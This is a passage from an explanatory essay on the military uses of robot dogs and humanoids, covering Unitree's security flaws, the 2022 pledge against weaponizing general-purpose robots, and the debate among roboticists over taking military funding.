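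Military buyers do not always insist on security, though. In September 2023 the US Army obtained a waiver from rules that favour American products to buy two Unitree Go2s. In its paperwork, the Army complained that American makers could not supply enough robots of satisfactory quality. Reuters could not establish whether the Army bought the robots. The Go2 later turned out to have a serious security flaw.

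### The holes in Unitree's robots

Unitree sells mainly to civilians, and independent researchers have repeatedly found security weaknesses in its products. In early 2025 they found that an older robot dog, the Go1, had a backdoor that could let outsiders reach it over the internet. Unitree replied that newer models, including the Go2 and its humanoids, had a more secure system and were unaffected, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025).

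That September two researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, published a different flaw in the newer models. Owners set up these robots by sending them a Wi-Fi network's name and password over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. An attacker within range could hide a command in that message, and the robot would run it with full control over its onboard computer when it restarted its Wi-Fi.

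This was worse than an ordinary bug because an infected robot could find and take over other Unitree robots nearby without anyone's help, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. The same fault affected two robot dog models and two humanoid models because they shared software. INCIBE does not trace the fault to the code from MIT, so the fault is not evidence that military research made the robots insecure.

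In August 2026 a third researcher disclosed two more ways to take control of a Unitree humanoid, one of them over Bluetooth. Owners could not find out which software version, if any, fixed the flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026).

Functional safety does not protect people from such an attack, because failure rates describe parts that break by chance, and an attacker can make every robot of one model misbehave at once. Fiorillo of Boston Dynamics told Congress that Chinese robots are less safe than his company's. Boston Dynamics competes with Unitree, so his claim alone would be weak evidence, but the researchers' findings support him on security.

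The American government responded in July 2026, when the Federal Communications Commission banned imports of new foreign-made humanoids on national-security grounds, according to AP's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). Martina reports that the ban also covers future models of robot dogs. The ban does not fix the robots that Americans already own.

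### The 2022 pledge

In October 2022 Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree promised not to arm their general-purpose walking and driving robots. Their letter, ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, also covers the software that makes such robots possible. The signatories said they would not help others add weapons and would check what customers intended to do "when possible". They said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

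The pledge is therefore compatible with military sales. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots made that point immediately, according to Fortune (2022). Digit's job at the Air Force base does not break the pledge, because Digit will inspect aircraft and carries no weapon. Boston Dynamics likewise sells robots to American and allied forces to examine suspected bombs and guard sites. The letter did not create an outside body to check whether signatories kept the pledge.

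The clearest test of the pledge came in 2026. Boston Dynamics had agreed to sell its robot dog Spot to a police supplier that wanted to fit it with flash-bang grenades, which stun people with light and noise. Former employees told Semafor that the company's ethics committee had approved the deal. Staff objected, fearing that police would use the robots against protesters, and Boston Dynamics soon withdrew. It said that the sale risked undermining the pledge, though the terms of the sale would have ruled out use against protests. The company kept its promise, but apparently only because its employees complained. After it emerged that the US immigration agency ICE was buying its robots, the company told WHDH that its sales terms strictly prohibit adding weapons.

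Unitree's record is much worse, though it is hard to prove that the company itself broke its word. Chinese state media have shown its robots firing rifles in army exercises. Its marketing manager said the company had learned of one exercise from the internet, according to Newsio (2024). He said Unitree could not control what buyers did but was considering how to prohibit military use.

Kharon's investigation makes that defence less convincing. At least eight universities that have bought Unitree's robots hold licences for classified defence work. One of them, North University of China, stated in documents from December 2022 that its purchase was for "weapon science and technology". Unitree had promised two months earlier to look at what its customers intended. Perhaps a dealer handled the sale and Unitree never saw the documents, but a serious check would have started with a university known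 for weapons research.

Americans have also armed Unitree's robots. In autumn 2023, US Marines mounted a rocket launcher on a Go1, and an American company sells a flamethrower-carrying robot dog, which Fiorillo identifies as a rebranded Unitree.

Other companies never accepted the idea behind the pledge. Weapons makers have mounted guns on Ghost Robotics' machines. Jiren Parikh, then Ghost Robotics' chief executive, said that the company would not tell government customers how to use its robots, although it sold only to the United States and its allies. Foundation, which makes humanoids, has moved from factory work towards the battlefield. Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026) reports that federal records and outside experts contradict some of Foundation's claims about its contracts and deployments, so the company may be less of a military supplier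 than it says.

### Refusing the money and defending it

Some roboticists refuse military money. Illah Nourbakhsh of Carnegie Mellon University is one of the few academics in his field who have done so, according to Connecticut Public's 2014 radio report *When Robots Can Kill, It's Unclear Who Will Be To Blame*. He accepted that DARPA's robotics challenge could lead to useful rescue robots, but argued that a robot that can drive a car and hold a power tool can also handle a rifle. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan has turned down military funding for most of his career, partly to show students that a computer scientist can succeed without it.

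Nourbakhsh worries about robots that work exactly as somebody intended, so better brakes or a lower failure rate would not address his concern. His objection is closer to the dispute over the Dallas police robot than to the engineering problems of lost links and geofences.

The political scientist Peter Singer, who wrote a book on military robots, criticized researchers who take military money and deny what it is for. He described one who was building a baseball-playing robot under a Navy contract and insisted that the robot had nothing to do with war. Singer pointed out that catching a fly ball is a lot like intercepting a missile.

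Universities draw similar lines. Widder and colleagues describe how Carnegie Mellon's computer science school, when debating the ethics of defence money, distinguished weapons research from other military research. It classed Crusher, an autonomous military vehicle, as non-weapons research because the university had not fitted any weapons to it. An engineer can't tell from that classification whether the Army might add weapons later.

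Defenders of the funding point to what it has produced. Brian Gerkey, then head of the foundation that maintains widely used free robot software, backed DARPA's challenge because he thought robots that could open doors and turn valves could have prevented much of the Fukushima disaster. Jaret Riddick, who oversaw the Army's walking-robot research, credits that research with starting the American robot dog industry. The researchers who spoke to Reuters wanted the government to keep publishing such work, even after Unitree profited from it.

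The two camps could agree on more than they seem to. Civilian engineers can inspect and fix a design more easily when it comes from published military research than when it is part of a secret product. Refusing military work also reduces safety if the most cautious engineers leave. OpenAI's most senior robotics executive resigned in March 2026 over the company's agreement with the Pentagon, according to AFP's *OpenAI senior robotics exec resigns over Pentagon deal* (2026). Her resignation made her objection public, but employees who stayed at Boston Dynamics and argued against a sale were able to stop it.
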